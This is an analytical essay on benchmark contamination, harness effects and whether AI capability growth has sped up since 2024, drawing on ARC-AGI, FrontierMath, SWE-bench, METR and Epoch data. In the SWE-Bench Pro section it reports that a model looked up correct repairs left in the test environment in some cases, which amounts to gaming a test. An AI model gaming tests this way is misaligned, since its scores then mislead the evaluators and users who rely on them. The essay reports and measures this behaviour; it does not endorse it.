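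| Set | Who can see the problems | How answers could still leak |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI, semi-private | ARC Prize, and developers' servers during tests | A developer keeps the data despite its agreement |
| ARC-AGI, private | ARC Prize and a few trusted parties | One of those parties leaks them |
| FrontierMath, main part | Epoch AI and OpenAI, with solutions | OpenAI trains on them |
| FrontierMath, holdout | Epoch AI, and OpenAI without solutions | OpenAI works out the solutions itself |
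| SWE-Bench Pro, public (731 problems) | Everyone | A developer trains on the projects' later code |
| SWE-Bench Pro, held-out (858) | Scale AI | The same, because the projects themselves are public |
| SWE-Bench Pro, commercial (276) | Scale AI, and developers' servers during tests | A developer keeps the data, or a startup's code leaks |

Secrecy doesn't prevent training on the test task, since a developer can have people or programs write thousands of similar grid puzzles.

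### o3 and the grid puzzles

In December 2024, OpenAI previewed o3, a model that writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reported that o3 solved 75.7 per cent of the 100 semi-private puzzles in ARC-AGI-1. Over the previous four years, the scores of OpenAI's GPT models had risen from 0 per cent (GPT-3) to 5 per cent (GPT-4o). ARC Prize called the result a "step-function increase".

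The preview generated six answers per puzzle to get that score. With 1,024 answers per puzzle and about 172 times as much computing, it reached 87.5 per cent. ARC Prize now estimates that the smaller run cost $26 per puzzle and the larger one $4,560. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the paper that introduced the benchmark's second version, gave figures of $200 and $20,000. A person would solve a puzzle for about $5.

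The jump looks smaller when compared with the results of other kinds of program. Simple programs that tried huge numbers of possible rules had solved up to half of the puzzles years earlier, and a combination of many competition entries scored 81 per cent on the private set. The abrupt change was in the performance of language models, and part of that rise came before o3, with OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1.

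Leaked answers probably don't explain the gain, since the semi-private puzzles weren't public. But OpenAI had trained the preview on 75 per cent of the public training puzzles, and ARC Prize had no version trained without them for comparison. As with MMLU and GSM8K, some of the gain may have come from training on the test task.

The preview scored 82.8 per cent on 400 public puzzles in the smaller run, 7.1 points more than on the semi-private ones. In the larger run the gap was 4.0 points. ARC Prize monitors this gap because it should shrink if the semi-private puzzles leak into training data. Here the gap narrowed between two runs of the same model because both scores were closer to 100 per cent in the larger run. With only 100 semi-private puzzles, both gaps could also be due to chance.

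### The released o3 on old and new puzzles

OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) gives much lower scores.

| Version of o3 | ARC-AGI-1, semi-private | ARC-AGI-2, semi-private |
|---|---|---|
| Preview, 6 answers per puzzle | 75.7% | no result given |
| Preview, 1,024 answers per puzzle | 87.5% | no result given |
| Released, low reasoning effort | 41% | 1.9% |
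| Released, medium reasoning effort | 53% | 2.9% |

At high effort, the released model returned answers to 37 of the 100 older puzzles. It got 82 per cent of those right, but ARC Prize left the result off its leaderboard because the model tended to return answers to the easier puzzles first. If the missing answers counted as wrong, the score would be about 30 per cent.

OpenAI confirmed that the released o3 was a different model. It accepted images, had less computing power for each answer, and had been trained further for chat and other products. OpenAI also said it hadn't trained this version directly on ARC-AGI, though some of the public puzzles were probably in its training data. With so many changes at once, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the drop came from the reduced computing power and how much from the lack of direct training. But 53 per cent is still far above GPT-4o's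 5 per cent, so a large part of the jump remained on the original items without direct training on the puzzles.

o3's score of 2.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 doesn't prove that its gain on the old puzzles failed to replicate, because ARC Prize designed the new puzzles to be harder for AI. The bell-curve model that Recht and colleagues used for ImageNet gives a rough estimate of how much this could shrink a gain. If the new puzzles are harder by exactly the amount that lowers o3 from 53 per cent to 2.9, the same shift would lower GPT-4o from 5 per cent to about 0.02. A gain of 48 points on the old puzzles would then appear as 3 points on the new ones, even though the difference in skill was the same. This calculation assumes that the skill carried over, so it can't prove that it did.

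In mid-2025, ARC Prize tested reasoning systems from every major laboratory and reported "common and complete failure on ARC-AGI-2". By July 2026, it was reporting a score of 92.5 per cent. A newer model had the ability that o3 had lacked about fifteen months earlier, so the 2025 scores did not mark a limit on what language models could do.

The 92.5 per cent result also needs checking. By then, ARC Prize had been sending the semi-private puzzles to developers' servers for more than a year, and developers had had just as long to train on similar puzzles.

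### 25 per cent or 10 per cent on FrontierMath

OpenAI announced in December 2024 that o3 had solved more than 25 per cent of FrontierMath. At that point OpenAI could see the solutions, and outsiders couldn't use the model. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed the figure was accurate, but The Decoder quotes him saying Epoch couldn't vouch for it until it had run its own test on the holdout problems.

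*OpenAI's o3* (Crouse, 2025) reports that the released o3 scored about 10 per cent when Epoch tested it in April 2025. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists three possible reasons for such gaps. OpenAI may have used a more powerful harness, it may have allowed more computing per problem, and the two tests covered different problems, 180 for OpenAI and 290 for Epoch. The model had also changed. According to Candid.Technology, Wenda Zhou of OpenAI said the company had made the released version cheaper to run and more useful in general.

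The difference in problem sets can't explain the whole gap. Ten per cent of 290 is 29 problems. Even if the 290 included all of the original 180, and the released model solved none of the other 110, it would have solved only 29 of the 180, or 16 per cent. Apart from some random error, the remaining 9 points or more must come mainly from the model, the harness or the computing budget.

OpenAI's own announcements support this. Glazer pointed out that the ones for o3 and its smaller relative o3-mini each gave two scores, one of 10 per cent or less and one of at least 25 per cent. Epoch's results, about 10 per cent for o3 and 11 per cent for o3-mini, are close to the lower scores. Glazer didn't know what produced the higher ones. He suggested extreme amounts of computing, extra tools or a majority vote over many answers, and he was fairly sure that the public could not get such performance from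 the models. He had seen the reasoning from the high-scoring o3-mini run. It was extremely long, and the model often caught its own errors.

A gap between a model's scores on developer-owned and holdout problems would be better evidence of a leak than a gap between its scores on two companies' tests, but 50 holdout problems allow only a rough comparison. If a model's underlying solve rate were about a quarter on both sets, its scores on the 50 holdout problems and 250 others would differ by up to 13 points in 95 per cent of cases through chance alone. Epoch could be confident of detecting training on the solutions only if it raised scores a great deal.

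Epoch AI can't share the OpenAI-owned problems and answers with other companies without OpenAI's written permission, so Google shouldn't have had the solutions. Epoch's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities*, which Google paid for, reports that the model solved 29 per cent of Tiers 1–3, the benchmark's base set, and 10 per cent of Tier 4, a smaller and much harder set. Google's model therefore passed the level that OpenAI had claimed earlier, in a test that Epoch ran.

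Because the problems are kept secret, readers can't judge what solving them required. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* illustrates this with a hypothetical rise from 30 to 60 per cent. The rise could reflect much better reasoning or just problems that turned out to be unexpectedly simple for an AI, and the scores would be the same in both cases.

In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest flagship, scored 97.6 per cent on Tier 4, according to the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* Epoch AI had corrected errors across the benchmark that June, so the problems differed slightly from those given to earlier models. Tier 4 now has 43 problems, two of which Epoch AI has published. The score matches 40 correct answers on the other 41. If OpenAI lacks the solutions to some of those 41, Astra missed at most one of that group, so leaked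 solutions are unlikely to be the main cause of its score. As with ARC-AGI-2, the low scores of 2025 were a poor predictor of how models would perform the following year.

### One model, two harnesses, the same day

The same model can also get very different scores on the same benchmark. ARC-AGI-3 consists of interactive games in which the model chooses actions. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, also from September 2026, ARC Prize reported two scores on the same day, 62.7 per cent with one harness and 99.9 per cent with another.

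The lower score comes from the Standard harness, which is nearly the same for every developer's model and lets a model carry forward only the notes it saves. The higher score comes from the Provider Adapter harness, which uses features designed by the model's developer. These can preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compress a long history so that the model can keep using it. In a game that takes many moves, a model that loses its earlier reasoning may have to work out the rules again.

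Neither new training nor new items can explain the 37-point difference. Comparing an older model's Standard score with Astra's 99.9 per cent would add those 37 points to the apparent jump between the models. ARC Prize uses the Standard score to compare models across developers, but that score may understate the ability of a model trained to rely on its saved reasoning, because the model must work without it. The higher score better indicates what a customer using OpenAI's own tools can achieve.

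Epoch AI saw the same effect on SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that scores rose significantly when Epoch retested key models after upgrading its harness, test environments and token limits in February 2026.

### Remembered repairs and faulty tests

The record on SWE-bench Verified rose from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in the six months before OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). To find out whether the remaining failures came from the models or the benchmark, OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of the 138 problems that o3 hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts.

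They found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of the 138 problems. In 35.5 per cent, the tests required details that the problem description didn't mention, such as a specific name for a new function. In another 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for features that nobody had asked for, and the remaining 5.1 per cent had other faults. These percentages don't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI had picked out problems that o3 found difficult.

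OpenAI also looked for memorised repairs. It had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about each problem for up to 15 turns, trying different prompts to draw out details. All three reproduced the original repair or exact wording from the description for some problems. Gemini did so for one problem when given only its identification number. GPT-5 knew the solutions and could have given them away, so OpenAI had another model check the strongest cases for leaks.

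These findings show that the models had seen some of the problems, but not how many points this added to their scores. One clue is that GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. They make up 6.2 per cent of the benchmark, about as much as the record had risen in six months. OpenAI doesn't report how many of these problems earlier models had solved, so the match may be a coincidence.

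A good programmer who has never seen the original repair will fail a test that requires a function name the problem doesn't mention, but a model that remembers the leaked repair may pass. The 59.4 per cent corresponds to 82 faulty problems, which leaves 418, or 83.6 per cent of the benchmark. Anthropic later reported a score of 95.0 per cent for its Claude Fable 5, according to Morph, a company that sells AI coding tools. If that score covers all 500 problems, the model passed at least 57 of the 82 faulty ones. It may have remembered some repairs or guessed some details from the surrounding code, or some of the problems may be less faulty than OpenAI's reviewers judged.

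OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended the public set of SWE-Bench Pro instead. Its search for memorised repairs had found far fewer cases in that set, and no model had reproduced a whole repair. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, a later OpenAI audit, estimated that about 30 per cent of the set's problems were also faulty, and OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. Some of the faults raise scores because weak tests let incomplete repairs pass.

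The same audit notes that the best score on the public set rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. Some of that rise probably came from changes in how people ran the tests. Scale's early score for GPT-5 was about 23 per cent, but its leaderboard now gives the model 41.8 per cent at high reasoning effort. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* reports that some models on the board were limited to 50 turns per problem and others to 250.

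### Public and commercial code

In Scale's early results, GPT-4o scored 4.9 per cent on public code and 3.6 on commercial code. GPT-5 scored 23.1 and 14.9, and Claude Opus 4.1 scored 22.7 and 17.8. Compared with GPT-4o, GPT-5 gained 18.2 points on public code but only 11.3 on commercial code, while Opus 4.1 gained 17.8 and 14.2.

Commercial code may be harder to repair, and converting the scores with the bell-curve model partly allows for this. On the converted scale, GPT-5 kept about 82 per cent of its gain and Opus 4.1 about 97 per cent. Most of the improvement since GPT-4o therefore carried over to code the developers are unlikely to have seen.

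For newer models, Morph has copied the scores from Scale's two leaderboards. The four models below used the same harness on both sets.

| Model | Public set | Commercial set | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.1 (Meta) | 61.5% | 51.5% | −10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | 59.1% | 43.4% | −15.7 |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 55.0% | 44.7% | −10.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 51.9% | 47.1% | −4.8 |

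Each difference has a margin of error of 6 or 7 points, and probably more, because problems from the same project resemble each other. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 scored 6.5 points higher than Muse Spark on public code and 6.8 points higher on commercial code, so the gain carried over completely. GPT-5.4 scored 7.2 points higher than Claude Opus 4.6 on public code but 3.7 points lower on commercial code. That reversal is only just larger than its margin of error and is the most striking of six possible pairs, so it is weak evidence that GPT-5.4 had an unfair advantage on the public problems.

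Other models' scores drop much more between the two leaderboards. Claude Sonnet 4's score falls from 42.7 per cent on the public set to 9.1 per cent on the commercial set, but Scale may have given it a larger budget on the public set.

Morph describes a March 2026 report that the harness behind the four newer results left each project's full history, including the correct repair, in the test environment. In a sample of 100 problems, Claude Opus 4.6 looked up the answer this way in 21 per cent of cases. The maintainers closed the report within a week, but Scale hasn't said whether its scores come from the corrected version. Keeping problems private can't prevent this kind of leak, because the model finds the answer during the test.

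Scale released a checked public set of 642 problems in September 2026, according to Morph. A better test for leaks would use the 858 held-out problems. They come from the same kind of open-source project as the public ones, so they should be closer to them in difficulty. Scale keeps the held-out problems for its own analysis and doesn't include scores on them in its leaderboards.

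## The faster trend since 2024, tested on four measures

A benchmark such as SWE-bench is a poor guide to whether progress has sped up over several years, because weak models all score near zero on it and strong ones soon get close to the top. Two research groups have built scales that cover a much wider range of ability. On both, the best AI models have improved faster since 2024 than before, so the jump here is a change of slope.

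### How Epoch AI puts many benchmarks on one scale

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives each model a single score based on its results on many benchmarks. The method comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a joint project of Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, which paid for it. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark depends on how far its capability exceeds the benchmark's difficulty:

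$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b(C_m - D_b)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

$C_m$ is the capability of model $m$, $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$, and $\alpha_b$ sets how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The logistic function $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 per cent. If $\alpha_b$ is 1, a model one unit above the difficulty scores 73 per cent, and a model two units above it scores 88 per cent.

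The formula makes it possible to compare models that have never taken the same test. Suppose model A scores 27 per cent on an easy benchmark and model B scores 73, which puts B two units above A. On a harder benchmark B scores 12 per cent and model C scores 50, which puts C two units above B. C is then four units above A, although A never took the harder test.

Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible combinations. They fitted all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together to bring the predicted scores as close as possible to the real ones. The scores alone don't fix the scale, because adding the same number to all capabilities and difficulties leaves every prediction unchanged. Epoch AI therefore sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, as *Frontier Lag* (2026) explains. Differences between ECI scores can be used to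 measure the rate of progress, but ratios of the scores are meaningless.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a research nonprofit, uses almost the same formula but measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) began with 170 tasks. Sixty-six are single steps that take a person one to 30 seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a script. Another 97 take between a minute and 30 hours, and the other seven are eight-hour problems in machine-learning research.

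Skilled professionals then attempted most of the tasks while METR timed them. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, though for 21 tasks the researchers had to estimate it. Each AI model made about eight attempts at each task, and every attempt counted as a success or a failure. For each model they fitted

$$p = \sigma\big(\beta(\log h - \log t)\big)$$

where $p$ is the chance of success on a task that takes people time $t$, and $\beta$ sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is $h$, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Here $\log h$ does the job of capability and $\log t$ the job of difficulty.

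Kwa and colleagues found that the task length at which models succeed 80 per cent of the time is four to six times shorter than $h$. If it is five times shorter, $\beta$ is about 0.86. A model with a one-hour horizon would then complete 80 per cent of 12-minute tasks and 23 per cent of four-hour tasks.

The absolute lengths of the horizons are uncertain. On repairs to METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. If all the task times were too long by the same factor, every horizon would be too long by that factor, but the doubling time would not change. An error that grew with task length would distort the doubling time too.

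Neither method uses release dates. A bend in the trend can appear only afterwards, when researchers plot the fitted scores against time.

### The first signs of a bend

Kwa and colleagues estimated that the longest time horizon of any model doubled about every seven months from 2019 to early 2025 (207 days, with a 95 per cent interval from 166 to 240). But OpenAI's o3 was above this trend by more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.006), and they suggested that growth in 2024 and early 2025 might be faster. They had little confidence in this, since only seven leading models came from those years.

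On SWE-bench Verified, a separate set of tasks, the horizon doubled in about 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. This replication is weaker than it looks because the SWE-bench Verified annotators underestimated how long the easiest tasks take, which made the weaker models' horizons too short and exaggerated the growth.

Ho and colleagues found a similar acceleration in their capability scores. The slope rose from 0.352 units a year to 0.689 in April 2024, a factor of 1.95. But when they ran their method on simulated histories with perfectly steady progress, it falsely reported an acceleration in 38 per cent of cases on average.

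Epoch AI then examined the ECI scores of 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025. It kept the 17 that had set a new record and fitted a line with one bend:

$$y = a + bt + c\,\max(0,\, t-\tau)$$

The slope is $b$ before the date $\tau$ and $b + c$ after it. Of 5,000 dates tried, 8 April 2024 fitted best. The record grew by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 points a year afterwards, which Epoch AI describes as a 90 per cent acceleration. Epoch AI also found a 40 per cent acceleration in METR's series, in October 2024.

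Epoch AI compared the bent line with a straight one using AIC and BIC, two standard scores that reward a close fit and penalise extra parameters. The bent line scored better on both, and still did in 80 to 90 per cent of resampled datasets. The size and date of the change are much less certain, with 90 per cent intervals of 1.3 to 3.1 times for the speed-up and March 2023 to August 2024 for the date.

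Part of the contrast comes from a lull just before the bend. According to Epoch AI's table, the record rose by only 0.8 points between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, five weeks before the bend. The lull was probably real, since GPT-4's March and November 2023 versions have nearly the same horizon on METR's updated tasks, 3.5 and 3.6 minutes. But including a slow year in the earlier average makes an ordinary recovery look more like an acceleration. Also, only six of the 17 records precede the bend, and four of those are from before 2023, a period for which Epoch AI warns that its estimates are highly uncertain.

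### Later models and a revised set of tasks

If the faster trend had been an accident of a few models, later models should have fallen back towards the earlier, slower trend. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives doubling times that include 2025 models. It also uses a revised set of tasks, so it tests the trend on new models and, in part, on new items.

| Models included | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks |
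|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days (with the original values for models before 2023) |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The middle column is the cleaner test because the tasks stay the same while new models join the series. On those tasks, the horizon has doubled every 109 days since 2024, compared with 143 days in the earlier estimate, so the later models more than kept up the faster pace. The 196-day figure also includes these recent models, so the pace before 2024 must have been slower than that.

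For the revised set, METR dropped 15 tasks, added 73 and changed 53 others. It raised the number of tasks that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31, though it has measured human times for only five of those. The faster trend appears on this set too, but its speed depends heavily on the choice of tasks. A doubling time of 196 days means growth of about 3.6 times a year, compared with about 10 times at 109 days and about 17 times at 89 days. The revision lowered the horizons of two GPT-4 versions by 35 and 57 per cent and raised GPT-5's by 55 per cent, which steepened the line between them.

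The older trend soon looked like a poor forecast as well. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, whose author works at METR, discusses forecasts made when Claude Opus 4.5 held the record with a horizon of about five hours. Extending the 2019–2025 trend implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. A month later, the author already considered the forecasts for software engineering much too conservative.

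### Eight curves and four measures

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) is the most thorough test so far. It covers the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, and two other indices that Epoch AI built with logistic formulas. One combines individual questions from several mathematics tests, including MATH, FrontierMath and practice papers for the AIME competition. The other uses WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models write programs that sort data into categories.

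Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure, where $y$ is the score and $t$ is time.

| Curve | Formula | How progress behaves |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | $a + bt$ | Constant pace |
| Reasoning split | One straight line for reasoning models, another for the rest | Level and pace can both differ between the two kinds |
| Broken line | Straight, with one bend if the data justify it | The pace can change once |
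| Log-augmented line | $a + t(b + c\ln t)$ | The pace rises, but ever more slowly |
| Quadratic | $a + bt + ct^2$ | The pace rises by a constant amount each year |
| Power law | $a + b(t+t_0)^p$, with $p > 1$ | The pace rises at a rate that depends on $p$ |
| Exponential | $a + be^{ct}$ | The pace rises by a constant percentage each year |
| Hyperbolic | $a + b/(t_0 - t)$ | The score becomes infinite at a finite date |

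A curve with more adjustable numbers nearly always fits the past better, even if it's useless for prediction. Epoch AI therefore judged the curves by how well they predicted later releases. For the ECI, it first fitted each curve to the scores up to June 2024, predicted the scores that came afterwards and recorded the errors. It then added the next release to the data and repeated the process until it ran out of releases. The errors go into one figure, the root mean square error:

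$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}$$

Here $\hat{y}_i$ is the predicted score of a later model and $y_i$ is its actual score. If a curve predicts 138, 142 and 143 for three models that score 140, 143 and 147, the errors are 2, 1 and 4, and the RMSE is about 2.6. Epoch AI decided in advance to rank the curves mainly by their errors over the six months after each cut-off.

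The choice of models could also affect the result. A company that releases many small upgrades adds more points to the plot than one that saves them for a single large release. To check this, Epoch AI prepared the data in four ways. It used only models that set records, then only the main numbered releases of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, then the best score available on each day, and then the records with straight lines filling the gaps between them. The main conclusions were the same each time. Epoch AI also dropped single observations or short stretches of data to see which curves were so close to the top-ranked curve that a small change would reverse the ranking.

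On the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index, the reasoning split predicted best. Reasoning models started at a higher level than the others and then improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves also did well on individual measures, and Epoch AI concludes that it can't determine an exact rate. That uncertainty is small for forecasts of the next few months but enormous for forecasts of the next few years, because one of the candidate curves reaches infinity.

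The split helps explain why Epoch AI's earlier analysis dated the bend to April 2024, although the first reasoning model in its table, o1-preview, came out in September. That analysis fitted a bent line whose two halves had to meet, so it couldn't show a jump. Suppose, using invented numbers close to Epoch AI's estimates, that scores rose by 8 points a year until September 2024, then jumped by 4 points and rose by 16 a year. The new line is $4 + 8x$ points above the old one $x$ years after the jump, so if it is extended backwards, the two meet where $4 + 8x = 0$, half a year before the jump. A continuous line would therefore bend around March 2024, even though nothing changed then.

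Predicting later releases is a better test than closely fitting past ones, but it differs from a forecast made at the time. Epoch AI chose its candidate curves in 2026, when it already knew that reasoning models had arrived. In June 2024 nobody could have fitted a separate line to these models, because the data contained none. The study is good evidence that two lines describe these years well, but much weaker evidence that anyone could have seen the change coming. The label "reasoning models" also covers several changes that came within a few months of each other. Developers began to use more computing power on each answer, did more reinforcement learning after the main training, and had models write out their reasoning.

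On WeirdML V2, a single straight line predicted best, with no sign of acceleration. Epoch AI gives two possible reasons. The first is that a model gets only five attempts to submit working code and has no outside tools, and developers haven't focused their recent reinforcement learning on such conditions. If so, the acceleration is real but limited to certain kinds of work. The second is that there is only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so the test could easily miss an acceleration. In that case, the result is weak evidence either way.

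### What the measures have in common

The three measures that bend in the same way aren't independent replications, because many of the same models appear in all three series. The measures also share subjects, mainly programming and mathematics, and some items, since FrontierMath contributes to both the ECI and the mathematics index. Developers have trained models heavily on this kind of work because a program can check the answers.

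Ho and colleagues fitted a formula that converts their capability score $C$ into a time horizon of $\exp(3.69C - 4.58)$ minutes. By this formula, their slope from before April 2024 corresponds to a doubling time of 195 days, and their later slope to one of 100 days. Both are close to METR's own figures. But the formula is based on models that both groups measured, so the match shows that progress speeds up similarly on both scales, which could also happen if both were distorted in the same way.

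The acceleration may be real but narrow, with models improving faster only at the work developers trained them for. Alternatively, changes in the scales may have created the appearance of acceleration when no ability was improving faster than before.

Suppose, for example, that models' knowledge has always improved by 8 points a year and their multi-step reasoning by 16. An index that relies on knowledge tests before 2024 and reasoning tests afterwards would double its slope in 2024, although neither ability had accelerated. The ECI is open to this kind of error because it describes each model with one number while the mix of benchmarks changes. Its weights are also partly accidental. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would in effect double its influence.

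METR gives every model the same tasks, but a weak model's horizon depends mostly on the one-step tasks and a strong model's on tasks with many steps. As with GPT-3's sums, a small gain on single steps becomes a large gain on a task that needs every step to be right. Steady improvement could therefore look faster once models reach the longer tasks. Kwa and colleagues noticed a break in success rates at a task length of about a minute, where the one-step tasks end.

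That break probably isn't large enough, or late enough, to explain the change. Using only the longer tasks, Kwa and colleagues found that growth from 2023 to 2025 was about 20 per cent faster than the trend for the whole series. A fall in doubling time from 196 days to 109 is an 80 per cent increase in the growth rate. GPT-4 had also passed the one-minute mark in March 2023, a year before the trend appears to speed up.

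A second irregularity lies closer to the right date. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models. METR's formula assumes that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. They replaced that line with a flexible curve $f$ that could take any rising shape:

$$\log\frac{p_j(t)}{1-p_j(t)} = A_j - \beta f(\log_2 t)$$

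$A_j$ is the ability of model $j$. The fitted curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so tasks in that range are about equally hard for AI. A model whose horizon grows from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to five hours, although both horizons grow tenfold. The best models crossed this range between early 2023 and late 2024, when the trend seemed to bend.

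Nguyen and Fithian also compared METR's published horizons with the ability scores $A_j$ from a fuller version of their model that allows for differences between tasks of the same length. These scores aren't converted into human time, so the flat stretch can't distort them in the same way. After a simple rescaling, the scores matched the logarithm of METR's horizons almost exactly ($R^2$ = 0.996). The shape of METR's trend therefore doesn't depend on whether human time is an even measure of difficulty.

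Growth also stayed fast after the models left the flat stretch. On METR's revised tasks, the horizon rose from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 in November, which is one doubling every 113 days. The estimate is rough because the true horizon of Opus 4.5 could be as low as 170 minutes, which would make the doubling time 182 days.

The strongest argument against a common artefact is that no single distortion would explain the faster trend on both main measures. New benchmarks could distort the ECI's trend but not that of METR's revised series, which tests old and new models on the same tasks. Longer tasks could steepen METR's trend, but the ECI doesn't use task length. If both accelerations were artefacts, two separate distortions must have appeared within a few months of each other. That is possible, because developers and benchmark builders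 both turned to multi-step problems in this period, but a real acceleration in programming and mathematics is the simpler explanation. This is not evidence that progress sped up in other subjects.

### A measure that could settle it

WeirdML V2 can't separate these explanations. We would expect a straight line if the acceleration were narrow, because developers haven't targeted this benchmark, and also if the acceleration came from a changing mix of tests, because WeirdML V2 is a single benchmark.

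A better measure would use two new sets of tasks that researchers fix in advance and keep private. One set would cover programming and mathematics. The other would cover work that a program can't grade, such as editing a long report or judging a legal argument. Experts would grade this work without knowing which model produced it. Each set would need tasks from very easy to very hard, and every model would attempt every task. The three explanations predict different results for this measure.

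| Explanation | Programming and mathematics | Other work |
|---|---|---|
| Progress sped up in general | Faster since 2024 | Faster since 2024 |
| Progress sped up only where programs can check the answers | Faster since 2024 | Steady |
| The mix of tests changed | Steady | Steady |

The main obstacle is measuring the slope before 2024, because developers withdraw older models. Partly for this reason, METR could re-estimate only 14 of 33 models on its revised tasks. The record of newer models also has gaps, since METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that it may skip some releases. Researchers could instead use models that anyone can download, such as Meta's Llama series, whose versions from 2023 onwards are still available. Those models are usually behind the best closed ones, but a general acceleration should show up in them too, perhaps a few months later.

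An easier check, which needs no new tasks, is to refit the ECI on the knowledge and writing benchmarks alone and look for a bend in 2024. *Frontier Lag* notes that the individual benchmark scores behind the index are public, and sorts the benchmarks into coding, mathematics, agentic tasks, knowledge and writing. The refitted index would be less certain than the full one, because it would use fewer scores and the best models already answer most of the older knowledge questions correctly.

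## Claude Mythos Preview and the jump of April 2026

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which scored far above the company's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, on many benchmarks. Anthropic judged it too skilled at cyberattacks for general release and offered it only to organisations that maintain important software, through a programme called Project Glasswing. AI progress had already sped up in 2024, and some people took the new scores as a sign that it was speeding up again.

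### The slope ratio

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model measures the jump with the Anthropic ECI (AECI), the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It uses Epoch AI's method, but most of its several hundred benchmarks are internal to Anthropic. Few models have scores on both the internal and the public benchmarks, so AECI scores aren't directly comparable with public ECI scores.

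Anthropic kept only the models that had set a company record and plotted their scores against time. It then chose a breakpoint, fitted one line to the scores before it and another to the scores after it, and divided the later slope by the earlier one to get the slope ratio. A ratio of 1 means the pace did not change, and a ratio of 2 means scores grew twice as fast after the breakpoint.

The ratio of the later slope to the earlier one ranged from 1.86 to 4.3 when the breakpoint was set at each of the three models before Mythos Preview. The ratio was lowest with the breakpoint at Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025), where the slope rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year. It was highest with the breakpoint at Opus 4.6 (February 2026), where the slope rises from 15.7 to 67.4. The earlier slopes are almost the same, so the difference between these ratios comes almost entirely from the later slopes.

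### Why one model moves the ratio so much

Suppose a new model is $a$ months ahead of the old trend and comes out $d$ months after the breakpoint. In $d$ months the company has then made $d + a$ months of progress at the old pace, and the slope ratio is

$$R = \frac{d+a}{d} = 1 + \frac{a}{d}$$

Anthropic gave the figures needed to estimate $a$ when it released Claude Opus 4.7 later in April. A line through Anthropic's record-setting models up to Opus 4.6 rises by 13.6 points a year, and Mythos Preview is 5.8 points above that line, or about 5.1 months ahead.

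| Breakpoint | Months before Mythos Preview | Ratio from the formula | Anthropic's ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.4 | 2.2 | 1.86 |
| Opus 4.6 | 2.0 | 3.6 | 4.3 |

The formula doesn't match Anthropic's ratios exactly, because Anthropic fitted both lines to the data, while the formula assumes the second line starts on the first. But it explains the wide range. The model's lead is the same in both rows, and only the number of months it is divided by differs.

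The ratio also depends on the release date. If Anthropic had announced the same model three months later, its lead would have been 2.1 months instead of 5.1, and the ratio from Opus 4.6 would have been 1.4 instead of 3.6. *How good is Mythos?*, a May 2026 analysis, points out that the comparison dates other models from their general release, but Mythos Preview had no general release. It adds that companies often present a model's results, or give a few customers access, well before general release.

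A one-point error in the AECI score would also change the ratio, by about 0.4 with the later breakpoint and by 0.2 with the earlier one, because a one-point gain took about 0.9 months at the old pace. Anthropic describes the error bars on Mythos Preview as quite large, because few of its benchmarks are hard enough to measure such a capable model precisely.

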